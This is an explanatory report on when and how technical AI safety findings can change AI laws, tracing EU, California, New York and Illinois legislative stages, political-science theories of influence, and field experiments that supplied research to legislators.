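# When Technical Safety Evidence Changes AI Law: Influence at Each Stage of Legislation

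## How bills become law and what counts as evidence changing them

Laws on artificial intelligence depend on claims about what AI systems can do and how they go wrong. Researchers in universities, companies, government institutes and non-profits test those claims, for instance by measuring whether a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and many of them hope that lawmakers will use the results. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for companies that build the most capable models, but it is unclear how often research changed those rules, or at what point in the drafting.

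Suppose a team discovers that a popular model, after a little further training, will give a novice usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The team can publish now, before anyone has drafted a bill. It can spend some months on stronger experiments and present them to a committee considering a bill. Or it can wait for independent replication, by which time the law may have passed and only an agency's detailed rules may still be open to change. Waiting makes the finding more solid but may leave nobody with the power to act on it. If the team publishes early, officials may not yet be working on anything the finding could change. To choose sensibly, the team has to know who is writing the text at each stage and who else can still change it.

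### The route through the European Union

In the EU, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the union's executive, can propose a law. Its officials first consult companies, governments, researchers and the public, sometimes using a white paper (a discussion document that sketches what a law might do). Anyone consulted can suggest what the law should say, but the officials draft the proposal and the Commission decides what it contains.

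A law's text can change a good deal before it is formally proposed. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives two examples from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission set up an expert group in 2018, and members soon said industry pressure had led the group to drop terms such as "red lines" from its recommendations. A leaked version of the Commission's white paper also contained a moratorium on facial recognition that was missing from the final version. The public knows of these changes only through a leak and insiders' complaints.

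The Commission then sends its proposal to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments. Both must agree on an identical text. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who coordinate their groups' amendments, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. In the Council, a working party of national experts discusses the technical points and the member states' ambassadors handle the politically sensitive ones, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The governments may then adopt a general approach, their common negotiating position. This is probably the easiest period for a research team to influence the text, since many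 people can propose wording and the first reading has no time limit.

It gets harder once Parliament's committee has voted. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 187 committee mandates for negotiation in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Members challenged 20 of them in the full chamber and overturned none. (Parliament adopted another 93 mandates in plenary, so the chamber is not always a formality.)

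Negotiators from the three institutions then meet in closed meetings called trilogues. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. The Commission attends, officially to help the other two agree, though one expert whom Del Monte cites thinks it defends its own draft. They work from a "four-column" document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for compromise wording, which they revise constantly. A finding that supports wording in one of the first three columns gives a negotiator an argument for it. It is far harder for researchers to win a change that appears in no column, and they may not even know what the fourth contains that week. After a provisional deal, members of Parliament can still table amendments in principle, but adopting one would force a renegotiation with the Council.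 An EU court has observed that the legislators mostly adopt such deals "without substantial amendment".

The speed of the process also limits which studies can inform a law. Parliament and Council closed 86 percent of files at first reading in that term, and those files took 17 months on average, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). A laboratory that began an 18-month study on the day a bill was proposed would finish after the vote if the bill took the average time. The AI Act took longer, about three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to adoption.

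Rules are still drafted after a law is adopted. The Commission can adopt delegated and implementing acts under an existing law, and Parliament's committees consider whether to object. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Number of legislative and own-initiative reports* (2024) describes these acts as in effect "forms of administrative law". Codes of practice, and later laws that delay a duty, can also change what companies must do.

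The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models leave room for new findings at this late stage. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many different products; earlier drafts also used the term "foundation model". The definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur quotes in *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Models with "systemic risk" carry heavier duties, and the law presumes such risk above a threshold of training computation. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators called for adjusting that threshold over time and told the EU's AI Office to engage with scientists, among others, when preparing the adjustments.

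### The route through an American state

California bills often begin outside the legislature. A group called the sponsor suggests a law, and a senator or assembly member agrees to be its author. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's in-house lawyers, settles the wording with the author and sometimes, as Capitol Weekly notes, with the sponsor. At this stage a few people control the wording, so a researcher who knows one of them may get a sentence into the bill that would later take a committee vote to insert. After the bill is introduced, legislators must normally wait 30 days before acting on it, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

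Policy committees next consider the bill and can pass it with amendments. The bill's author presents it, witnesses may testify for or against it, and staff prepare an analysis that typically lists the organisations on each side. At this stage, a scientist can put a finding on the public record for the members about to vote on the wording.

Bills that cost money then go to an appropriations committee, where the process becomes much harder to follow. The California Budget & Policy Center describes the "suspense file", where the committee generally places any bill whose cost exceeds a fairly low threshold, which is $150,000 in the Assembly and as little as $50,000 in the Senate. Twice a year, the committee announces its decisions on hundreds of these bills in quick succession. Many come out with amendments. Those the committee holds are dead for the year, and the chairs typically do not explain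 why.

Most bills then need a simple majority on the floor, 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. The process then repeats in the other chamber, which gives a team that missed the first chamber's committees another chance to influence the bill. The second chamber typically amends the bill again, and the first must either agree to the changes or send the bill to a conference committee of three members from each chamber.

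The governor can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it; overrides are extremely rare. In New York the governor can also negotiate changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. In this practice, known as the chapter amendment, the governor signs the bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass the agreed changes. The state's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, was changed this way, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amending bill repealed the article both chambers had passed and replaced it with a new one.

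All three state laws apply to frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model. A "large" frontier developer, which has extra duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, counting its affiliates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the thresholds in New York and Illinois materially identical.

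Agencies then take over, and their powers differ. New York gave rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. California's Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence" every year, starting by January 2027, and advise whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It can only recommend changes, so changing the 10^26 figure would still require a new bill. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state emergency agency will report from 2029 and may likewise recommend updates.

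### What counts as evidence, and what it can change

Technical safety evidence means findings about what a technology can do, how it fails or how an attacker can exploit it. Tests, measurements, demonstrations and risk analyses all qualify. Another competent person could check any of them by repeating the test or going through the analysis.

Expert opinion, by contrast, gets its weight from the person who holds it. An open letter mainly shows how many people hold a view and who they are. Company lobbying is an attempt to get legal text that suits the company, whatever material it submits. These categories constantly overlap. A developer's submission to a committee may be lobbying throughout and still contain the best measurements anyone has made. The Joint California Policy Working Group, which California's governor convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, used "empirical research,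 historical case studies, and modeling" in its report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That makes the report partly evidence and partly advice. One way to classify the influence of such a document is to ask whether drafters would have adopted the same recommendation without the measurements. If so, they were following opinion or authority.

Evidence might change five different things, and they vary in size:

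- Whether officials take up a problem at all. This is agenda-setting, which comes before any bill exists and tends to succeed only in a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.
- A clause. Late amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, as an analysis from the California Legislature records.
- A number. New York's chapter amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.
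- A date. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to hire an auditor.
- Whether the bill survives. A veto or a silent death on the suspense file ends a bill however good its text was.

Every case in that list is a real change to a law, but nothing so far indicates that evidence caused it. Legislators could have dropped the audit clause because of its cost, pressure from companies or a trade for votes.

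### Four tests of influence

In this report, evidence influences a law if the law's text or fate would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun a legislative session without the study, so the judgement has to rest on process tracing, which means reconstructing how people reached a decision from dated documents and interviews, and checking rival explanations against that record. Four tests make this judgement manageable.

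1. The evidence came before the change. This sounds trivial, but the relevant date is that of the first draft containing the new wording, which may be weeks older than the public amendment.
2. The new text matches the finding. A specific match, such as an unusual figure, counts for much more than a shared general concern.
3. Someone has documented a route from the evidence to the drafters, for example testimony, a staff memo or a meeting record.
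4. Rival explanations are weaker. The usual rivals are lobbying, party bargaining, public scandal and copying from another jurisdiction.

In an invented case, a state bill requires developers to test each model once, before release. In March a team publishes an experiment on a model that had passed such a test. After further training with 3 percent of the original computing power, the model gave dangerous help that it had not given in the release test. In May a committee amends the bill so that developers must test again after any further training that uses more than 3 percent of the original computing power. The timing is consistent with the experiment having influenced the amendment, provided that no draft of the amendment predates March. The figures also match, and 3 percent is unlikely to be chosen by chance. The finding had a route into the bill as well, because in April an aide writes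 to the team to ask what figure the bill should use.

Two other influences could each explain why the committee wanted a second test. A consumer group had been asking for repeat tests since January, without naming a figure. One large developer already repeated its tests and would have been glad to see competitors bear the same cost. Neither influence explains the 3 percent figure. It is fair to conclude that the figure came from the evidence, which may or may not have led to the clause itself.

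Lobbying will often be the hardest rival explanation to rule out. *Influence of lobbying in EU policy process phases* (2025), a review of existing studies, concludes that business lobbies dominate in the phases that require direct contact with legislators, while groups with social aims do better where the public is involved. If that is right, companies have the most access while drafters are settling the wording, which is also when a technical finding could change it.

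Poor records can also hide influence. In the court case on trilogues that Del Monte discusses, the judges pointed to the "absence of detailed and uniform minutes" when negotiators report back to their committees, and committee chairs in California rarely explain what happens on the suspense file. Evidence that mattered at these stages may therefore fail the test of a documented route. Failing the test then means only that nobody has shown influence, not that there was none. Open stages such as committee hearings will also seem somewhat more responsive to research, relative to closed stages, than they really are.

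A bill can cite a study that had no effect on its text, because a legislator who has already decided can ask staff for a study that supports the decision. The legislature's opening findings in SB 53 mention the working group's report, and the California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as seeking to implement the report's recommendations. But the bill dates from January 2025, and the group published its final report that June. Although parts of the final law may well come from the report, the citation doesn't show which ones. Identifying them requires comparing the January version of the bill with the later ones.

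New York's act contains a finding that repeats one of California's almost word for word, warning about systems that companies build without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". The drafters in Albany most likely copied it from the Californian statute, whether or not they had read any experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat the finding as a sign that research influenced them. It is just as easy to miss real influence. An aide can read a paper and change a number in a draft without citing anyone, and nobody will be able to trace the change to the paper unless the aide kept the email or agrees to an interview.

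## Theories of when information moves lawmakers

Political scientists and economists have proposed several reasons why a finding might change a bill at one stage but not at another, and they differ mainly on what lawmakers lack. In John Kingdon's theory lawmakers lack attention, in David Austen-Smith's they lack information they can trust, and in Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's they lack the time and staff to do the work. David Collingridge thought that regulators lack knowledge of a technology while it is new and power over it later.

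### Problems, solutions and politics

Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In their model, people carry favourite solutions around until a suitable problem turns up, rather than starting from a problem and looking for the best solution. The model also includes "decision makers looking for work", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

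Kingdon's multiple streams framework, as described in *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), divides policymaking into three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials give serious attention to a few of the many conditions that might worry them. In the policy stream, researchers, legislative staff and interest groups work on solutions. The politics stream covers elections, interest-group pressure and the national mood, by which Kingdon meant the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet in a policy window. Some windows, such as annual budgets, are predictable. Others follow a disaster or a scandal, and most close before anyone uses them.

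Political attention shifts much faster than solutions develop. Before a proposal can pass, specialists spend a long time criticising and revising it, until it looks technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the public and elected politicians. Kingdon called this "softening". A proposal usually also needs a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in attaching a favoured solution to whatever problem has the politicians' attention.

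Research that is ready before a window opens has a large advantage. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A finding can go into a draft within weeks if other specialists have already argued over it and someone has turned it into a workable rule. A team that begins its study when the window opens will probably miss it, because politicians tend to move on before anyone can work out options from scratch. Its results may still be useful when the next window opens.

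This applies more strongly to research on remedies than to research on dangers. Cairney and Zahariadis say that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers know that a solution exists. A laboratory that shows a model helping a novice with a pathogen, but has no safeguard to recommend, might therefore get lawmakers' attention without getting a clause into the law. They also say that officials respond more to changes in a measurement than to its level. For example, unemployment that has always been 10 percent attracts little notice, but a jump from 6 to 10 percent attracts more. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that has run the same test on several generations of models is more likely to get attention than one with a single alarming score.

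A policy window can also open while a bill is being drafted. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that ChatGPT appeared when the Council was one week from finalising its draft of the AI Act. Kingdon mostly explained how issues get onto the agenda, though, so his theory has to be stretched to cover a half-finished law.

### Whether anyone can see a window in advance

The political scientist Paul Sabatier and others objected that scholars seem to identify windows only after the fact. A scholar can infer that a window was open if a law passes and closed if it fails, so no outcome would count against the theory. Loose use of the theory has made this problem worse. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or standard chapters on the framework. They counted only 334 of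 these as applying the theory, based on a statement in the abstract.

Supporters have replied by specifying what a scholar must observe, apart from the outcome, before declaring a window open. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say that a problem opens a window only if an indicator worsens, a dramatic event occurs or an existing programme gets bad feedback, and if politicians also believe that ignoring the issue could cost them re-election. A political window requires a change in the government or parliament, or a shift in the national mood. The three scholars also recommend studying windows that did not lead to policy change. Zahariadis had compared the UK's 1993 decision to privatise British Rail with six earlier windows between 1974 and 1992. The comparison suggested that the result depends largely on the policy entrepreneur's position and strategy.

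This answers the objection better for historians than for a research team planning a study. Election dates are public, but politicians' private beliefs about their re-election often come out only in interviews and memoirs.

The multiple streams framework needed adapting for the EU, which has no single government and no obvious national mood. In a 2015 article on parliamentary systems, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer had already suggested that the streams must come together twice, once to get an issue onto the agenda and again for the decision. Herweg applied this to the EU, calling the two steps "agenda coupling" and "decision coupling". If she is right, a finding that persuades the Commission to propose a rule may need to be promoted again, with different people, when Parliament and the Council negotiate.

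*Explaining European agenda-setting using the multiple streams framework* (Herweg, 2016) tested the agenda-setting half of the framework on three directives about the natural gas market, passed in 1998, 2003 and 2009. The 1998 directive was a hard case because almost all the member states opposed it and could have blocked it, and the Commission depended on a mostly state-owned industry for technical information, as *Explaining the Regulatory Shift in the European Natural Gas Market* (Herweg, 2013) notes. The theory's conditions held for the first and third directives, but the second reached the agenda even though some were missing. This result shows that the theory can fail a test, which its critics had doubted, and suggests that not all its conditions are necessary, though three directives in one industry are limited evidence.

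### Informing a committee and informing a vote

Kingdon's theory explains little about why a politician would believe a finding. Austen-Smith (1992), in *Information and Influence*, addresses this with a mathematical model in which an interest group can inform legislators at two points. A law of strictness *b* has the outcome *y = b − t*, where *t* is an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a safety bill, *t* could be how dangerous a technology is, so that *y* measures how far the law goes beyond what the danger warrants. The full legislature, which Austen-Smith calls the House, wants *y* to be zero. The committee may want it somewhat higher, and the lobbyist may want it higher or lower. Each loses the square of the distance between *y* and the value it prefers.

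The game has four steps:

1. The lobbyist learns what it would cost to discover *t*, and decides whether to pay.
2. The lobbyist may speak to the committee.
3. The committee proposes a law, which the House can't amend.
4. The lobbyist may speak to the House, which chooses between the proposal and the status quo, *s*.

Only the lobbyist can learn *t*. Legislators can check whether a lobbyist who approaches them has done the research, but they can't check what it found, and the lobbyist faces no extra penalty for lying. Legislators know what the lobbyist wants, though, and discount the message accordingly.

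The committee can propose any strictness it likes, so almost any shift in its beliefs about *t* alters the text. The House can only accept or reject. However much the lobbyist knows, a speech at this stage amounts to "vote for it" or "vote against it". Suppose the proposal is stricter than the status quo. The House then prefers it whenever its estimate of *t* is above the midpoint between the two, and lobbying can change the vote only if

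E[*t* | lobbyist prefers *s*] < (*b* + *s*)/2 < E[*t* | lobbyist prefers *b*],

where E[*t* | …] is the House's estimate of *t* once it knows which option the lobbyist favours. If both estimates fall on the same side of the midpoint, the House learns something and votes as it would have done anyway. Austen-Smith concludes that informative lobbying nearly always has influence at the agenda stage and often has none at the vote.

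In one of his numerical examples, the lobbyist influences both the committee and the House. The existing law has a strictness of 0.3. The committee would like a law 0.05 stricter than the danger warrants, and the lobbyist would like one 0.3 stricter. If the lobbyist does the research and finds a danger above 0.33, it tells the committee, which proposes 0.71. Otherwise the lobbyist stays silent. The committee can't tell whether silence means a mild danger or no research, so it proposes 0.54. But if research shows a danger below 0.12, even the lobbyist thinks 0.54 is too strict. It tells the House, which keeps the existing law.

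The committee believes more of what a lobbyist says when their aims are closer. A lobbyist whose preferred outcome is 0.5 or more away from the committee's cannot influence the proposal, though it may still sway the vote. That limit applies when legislators are unsure whether the lobbyist has done any research. Surprisingly, the limit is lower, at 0.25, in related models where they know that it has.

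Austen-Smith calls the model "parsimonious in the extreme" and warns against reading too much into it. It has a single lobbyist and a single source of information. He studies only the equilibria in which the most information gets through, although there is always another in which nobody does research and nobody listens. The results therefore describe how much influence is possible rather than how much occurs. For technical evidence, the weakest assumption is probably that legislators can't check the finding. Other laboratories can repeat a published test, so a team that disagrees with a committee should have more influence than the model allows. The assumption looks more realistic in a closed negotiation with a day to decide, because nobody has time to repeat the test.

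The advantage of reaching whoever writes the proposal may also depend on the political system. *Lobbying and Legislative Bargaining* (Helpman and Persson, 1998) models lobbying through contributions rather than information. In its US-style system, policy strongly favours the legislator who sets the agenda, while in its European-style parliamentary system, policy favours the governing coalition and the agenda-setter has no particular advantage within it.

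### Lobbying as help for allies

Decades of studies have found that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying were mainly persuasion, they should concentrate on undecided legislators instead. Bribery by campaign contribution doesn't explain this pattern well either. Stratmann's estimates for the 1985 US farm bill imply that farm groups bought votes for only $180 each in extra contributions. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) points out that even ordinary people could afford a vote at that price.

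Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists mostly help their allies. Influencing a policy takes work, and legislators care about several issues at once and never have enough staff. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply analysis, intelligence about other legislators' plans, and labour. In this theory, lobbying lets legislators do more but doesn't change their preferences.

The effect of a lobbyist's help depends on its form. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech that a senator was going to give anyway, the senator gains a few free hours and may spend most of them on something else. If the lobbyist instead brings a good idea for an amendment, and the senator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it, the office puts more of its own effort into the lobbyist's issue. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient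 contributes too, and think it is more realistic than the first.

The theory implies that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most and will rarely approach the uncommitted. Committee leaders are especially attractive allies because they have professional staff and some control over the agenda. The theory also explains why legislators give access to research groups that can't offer money or voters, because credible analysis is useful in itself. Since casting a vote takes little effort, help should be most valuable while legislators are still writing the text.

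Research can influence a law without changing anybody's mind. If a senator wants a testing requirement but has no staff who can draft a workable one, and a laboratory supplies the missing details, the evidence has changed the law. Such cases are hard to prove because the senator's existing views could also explain the law. The best sign would be a technical detail in the law that the senator's office could not have produced alone.

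*What Happens After the Alarm?* (Hall and Miler, 2008) extends the idea to the period after a law has passed. Intervening when an agency carries out a law in a way they dislike takes legislators time and effort, and lobbyists can subsidise that work as well. A research group that was too late to influence a bill might still help a sympathetic legislator question the agency's rules.

Austen-Smith's model and Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory both suggest taking findings to like-minded legislators, though for different reasons. In Austen-Smith's model, legislators can believe the message because the sender's aims are close to their own. In the subsidy theory, allied legislators already believe it and need help acting on it.

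### Early control and late control

In *The social control of technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, regulators don't know enough about its harms to control it well, because many effects appear only when people deploy it widely, as the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. By the time the harms are plain, the technology may be so embedded in society and the economy that changing it is very hard. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, partly because systems change quickly and outsiders can't see how they work.

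A single bill poses the same dilemma on a smaller scale, as the pathogen team finds when it considers waiting for independent replication.

Legislatures still act when they lack information. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, argues that politicians facing uncertainty fall back on rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. Laboratory tests can reveal some harms before release, so lawmakers can know more at the early stage than Collingridge supposed. These tests are less useful for harms that depend on how millions of people end up using a product.

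Collingridge's own remedy was to keep decisions flexible or reversible instead of trying to predict everything, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. In legislation, that could mean a review date or a threshold that officials can adjust without a new bill, such as the AI Act's threshold for training computation. But a review clause does little about irreversible harm, and *The Tragedy of AI Governance* warns that Collingridge's approach risks acting too late.

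### Why the source of a finding matters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how two legislators' offices could receive the same report and react differently. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report would be if the risk were real than if it were not. A legislator might think a risk has a 20 percent chance of being real and support a new rule only if that chance rises above 50 percent. The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent, which is enough for the legislator to support the rule. A report from a partisan source, with a ratio of 2, would raise the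 same odds only to 0.5, or 33 percent, which is not enough.

The partisan's ratio is low because the partisan would often raise the alarm even if the risk were not real. Suppose an independent laboratory would report danger 60 percent of the time if the risk were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not, a ratio of 6. An advocacy group that would report danger 90 percent and 45 percent of the time in the same two cases has a ratio of 2. The group misses fewer real dangers than the laboratory does, but its warnings are weaker evidence that a danger is real.

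A report of no danger from the same group sways the legislator more than one from the independent laboratory. The group's report lowers the legislator's estimate from 20 percent to about 4 percent, while the laboratory's lowers it only to 10 percent. For a similar reason, the strict-minded lobbyist in Austen-Smith's example could sway the House by arguing against a stricter law.

Starting beliefs also matter. A legislator who gives the risk a 40 percent chance would reach 57 percent after the partisan report alone, while one who starts at 5 percent would reach only 24 percent after the independent one. Additional reports help if they are independent of one another. Three such reports, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8, but three that rest on the same experiment count as roughly one report.

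Real staff may not calculate like this, but they do seem to consider who is making the argument. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (LaPira, 2013) reports an experiment in which congressional staff took part in simulated lobbying on health policy. They gave priority to issues that credible coalitions promoted. Evidence-based arguments helped when participants used a decision rule under which strength on one criterion can't make up for weakness on another. A simulation differs from a working office, and field experiments with officials give a better idea of how large these effects are.

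### A rough calculation for each stage

For a finding to change a law at a given stage, the clause must still be open, the evidence must reach the person drafting it, the evidence must change that person's decision, and the change must survive into the final law. The chance of influence is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. We made this breakdown for this report rather than taking it from a published model, and the numbers below are illustrative guesses.

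| Stage | Clause open | Evidence reaches drafter | Changes the choice | Change survives | Chance of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.029 |
| Committee | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| Final talks | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.034 |

With these guesses, the committee stage ranks highest because none of its four factors is very low. Early on, nearly everything can still be changed, but the team may not know who is drafting, and negotiators will have many chances to undo the change later. In the final talks, few clauses can still be changed, but almost anything the negotiators agree on will become law.

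The ranking changes easily. If the team knows the official writing the first draft, the chance of reaching the drafter might be 0.6 instead of 0.3, and early drafting rises to 0.058, the highest of the three stages. If instead the negotiators have left the relevant clause unresolved, the chance that it is open in the final talks might be 0.25 rather than 0.15, and that stage ranks first at 0.057. The details of a particular bill, such as who knows whom and which clauses are still in dispute, matter more than differences this small between stages.

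A team can also try at more than one stage. If the three attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10 percent, but they wouldn't be, because a study that fails to convince a committee is likely to fail to convince the negotiators too. The calculation also leaves out the size of the change, so a new penalty figure counts as much as a decision about which companies the law covers.

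The theories address different columns of the table. Kingdon's policy windows concern whether there is an opportunity to change policy, Hall and Deardorff describe how evidence can reach the drafter through allies, and Austen-Smith's model and Bayes' rule describe whether the evidence changes a choice. Whether that change survives has received the least attention, although Herweg's separate coupling for decisions touches on it.

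### Predictions by stage

| Stage | Multiple streams | Austen-Smith | Lobbying as subsidy | Collingridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drafting | Finished research with a workable remedy can get in; new studies usually come too late | A finding can shift the text by degrees if the drafter and the source have similar aims | Research helps allies write proposals they lacked the staff to write | Control is easy, but knowledge is poor |
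| Committee | A proposal that specialists have already revised does better | The same, while the committee can still rewrite the text | Help is most useful to committee leaders and their staff | Knowledge improves as the text hardens |
| Final talks or vote | The streams must come together again for the decision (Herweg's EU version) | On a yes-or-no vote, information can only tip the result | Less useful, except to allies who are still negotiating text | Evidence is better, but few people can act on it |
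| After passage | A scheduled review is a predictable window | No prediction | Groups help allied legislators challenge agencies (Hall and Miler) | Change is costly unless the law was built to be flexible |

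## Field experiments that gave research to officials

Several research teams have tested whether information influences officials by giving it to a randomly chosen group of them. Random assignment addresses rival explanations, the hardest of the four tests of influence to satisfy. If chance decides which legislators get a briefing, party pressure and other lobbying should affect both groups about equally, so any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the briefing. The researchers also know when the information arrived and by what route. The trials with legislators measured earlier outcomes, such as clicks, public statements of support and the wording of newly introduced bills, but none measured the final text of a law.

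### Getting legislators' attention

One trial was about AI. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails gave expert information, some told a story, and the control emails only described the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked through to further material or signed up for a webinar.

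Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to favour either. This suggests that a safety researcher's technical fact sheet can get a legislator's attention, but probably works no better than an account of a single case. Some of the stories were about real failures, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Documented failures are also evidence, so the trial did not really compare evidence with anecdote.

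Legislators responded more in states that had not yet passed any law on AI. Many states have passed one since, so the same emails might have less effect today. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. This complicates Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help for overworked allies, since the offices that most need help may have nobody free to read a fact sheet.

A brief search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that gave lawmakers evidence about AI, so there is no experimental estimate of how they respond to test results from current models.

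Emails from researchers can also change how legislators talk in public. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports the SCOPE trial, which involved state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. Over about a year, 3,034 legislators and their staff received up to 75 short emails, each from a named researcher who linked to a fact sheet and offered to answer questions. Another 1,016 legislators received none. The team then searched the legislators' official social media accounts for about 200 phrases that indicate research, such as "data shows".

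Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 percent more pandemic posts containing research language (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 48 percent). The absolute difference was small, with an average of 1.59 posts each against 1.36 over 16 months, and about 70 percent of legislators wrote no such posts. The team didn't check whether the posts were accurate. It also didn't look at bills, so the trial provides little evidence about influence on law, though it may show that legislators read short summaries when they receive them regularly.

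### Help for offices that are writing bills

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, came closer to the text of laws. They tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme in the 2019–2020 US Congress, with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. They randomly assigned both the offices and the researchers to the programme or to control groups.

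The programme worked in this order:

1. A trained associate met each office's staff and asked what they were working on in child and family policy, and what they needed to know.
2. The associate matched the office with researchers who had the right expertise and had learned how to work with legislators without lobbying.
3. The researchers met the staff and answered requests, which could include briefs, testimony or comments on draft legal wording.

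Control offices received only publicly available research materials.

In the six months after the programme began, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills and resolutions on children and families, and 108 of these referred to research. About 23 percent more treated offices than control offices introduced at least one that referred to research. Treated offices were no more likely than control offices to introduce child and family bills, and the two groups had not differed before the trial. The help seems to have changed how offices wrote bills they were going to write anyway. Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024) interpret the result the same way in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

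This is the best experimental evidence that researchers can affect a bill at the drafting stage, and it fits Hall and Deardorff's prediction that help is most valuable while legislators are still writing. The programme helped legislators with what their offices already wanted to do rather than trying to change their views.

However, the coders counted a bill as using research if it mentioned studies, reported statistical results or called for new research, whether or not it followed the findings. Suppose studies find that home visits to new parents are effective only when they happen weekly. A bill that cites those studies but pays for monthly visits would count, as would one that only orders an agency to study the question. A bill that requires weekly visits but cites nothing would not count.

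The survey of congressional staff also gives reason for caution, because treated offices rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues but no more valuable for directly shaping policy. The team looked at bills as introduced, so nobody knows whether the research language survived committee or any of it became law.

Helping officials took a lot of researchers' time. Scott, Crowley and colleagues report that in an earlier pilot with ten congressional offices, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering requests. A safety laboratory could do this for a few offices but not for a whole legislature.

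### Briefings on bills already written

Other trials began after the bills had been drafted. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed the political scientist Adam Zelizer about one he ran in 2015 in an unnamed southern state legislature. Zelizer, then a doctoral student, was an unpaid intern for the legislature's veterans' caucus. He prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans, picked four at random for each of about 75 legislators, and spent about 15 minutes going through them in person with each one.

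Legislators cosponsored, or publicly signed on to support, 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1 percent of the others. That is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 times he explained a bill. The effect was largest among legislators who already tended to support the bill sponsor's other proposals, as both Austen-Smith's model and the subsidy theory predict.

One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected before the vote. Legislators who had heard about the error from Zelizer were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single bill that he picked out afterwards, but it suggests that legislators took in what the briefings said and weren't just responding to being visited.

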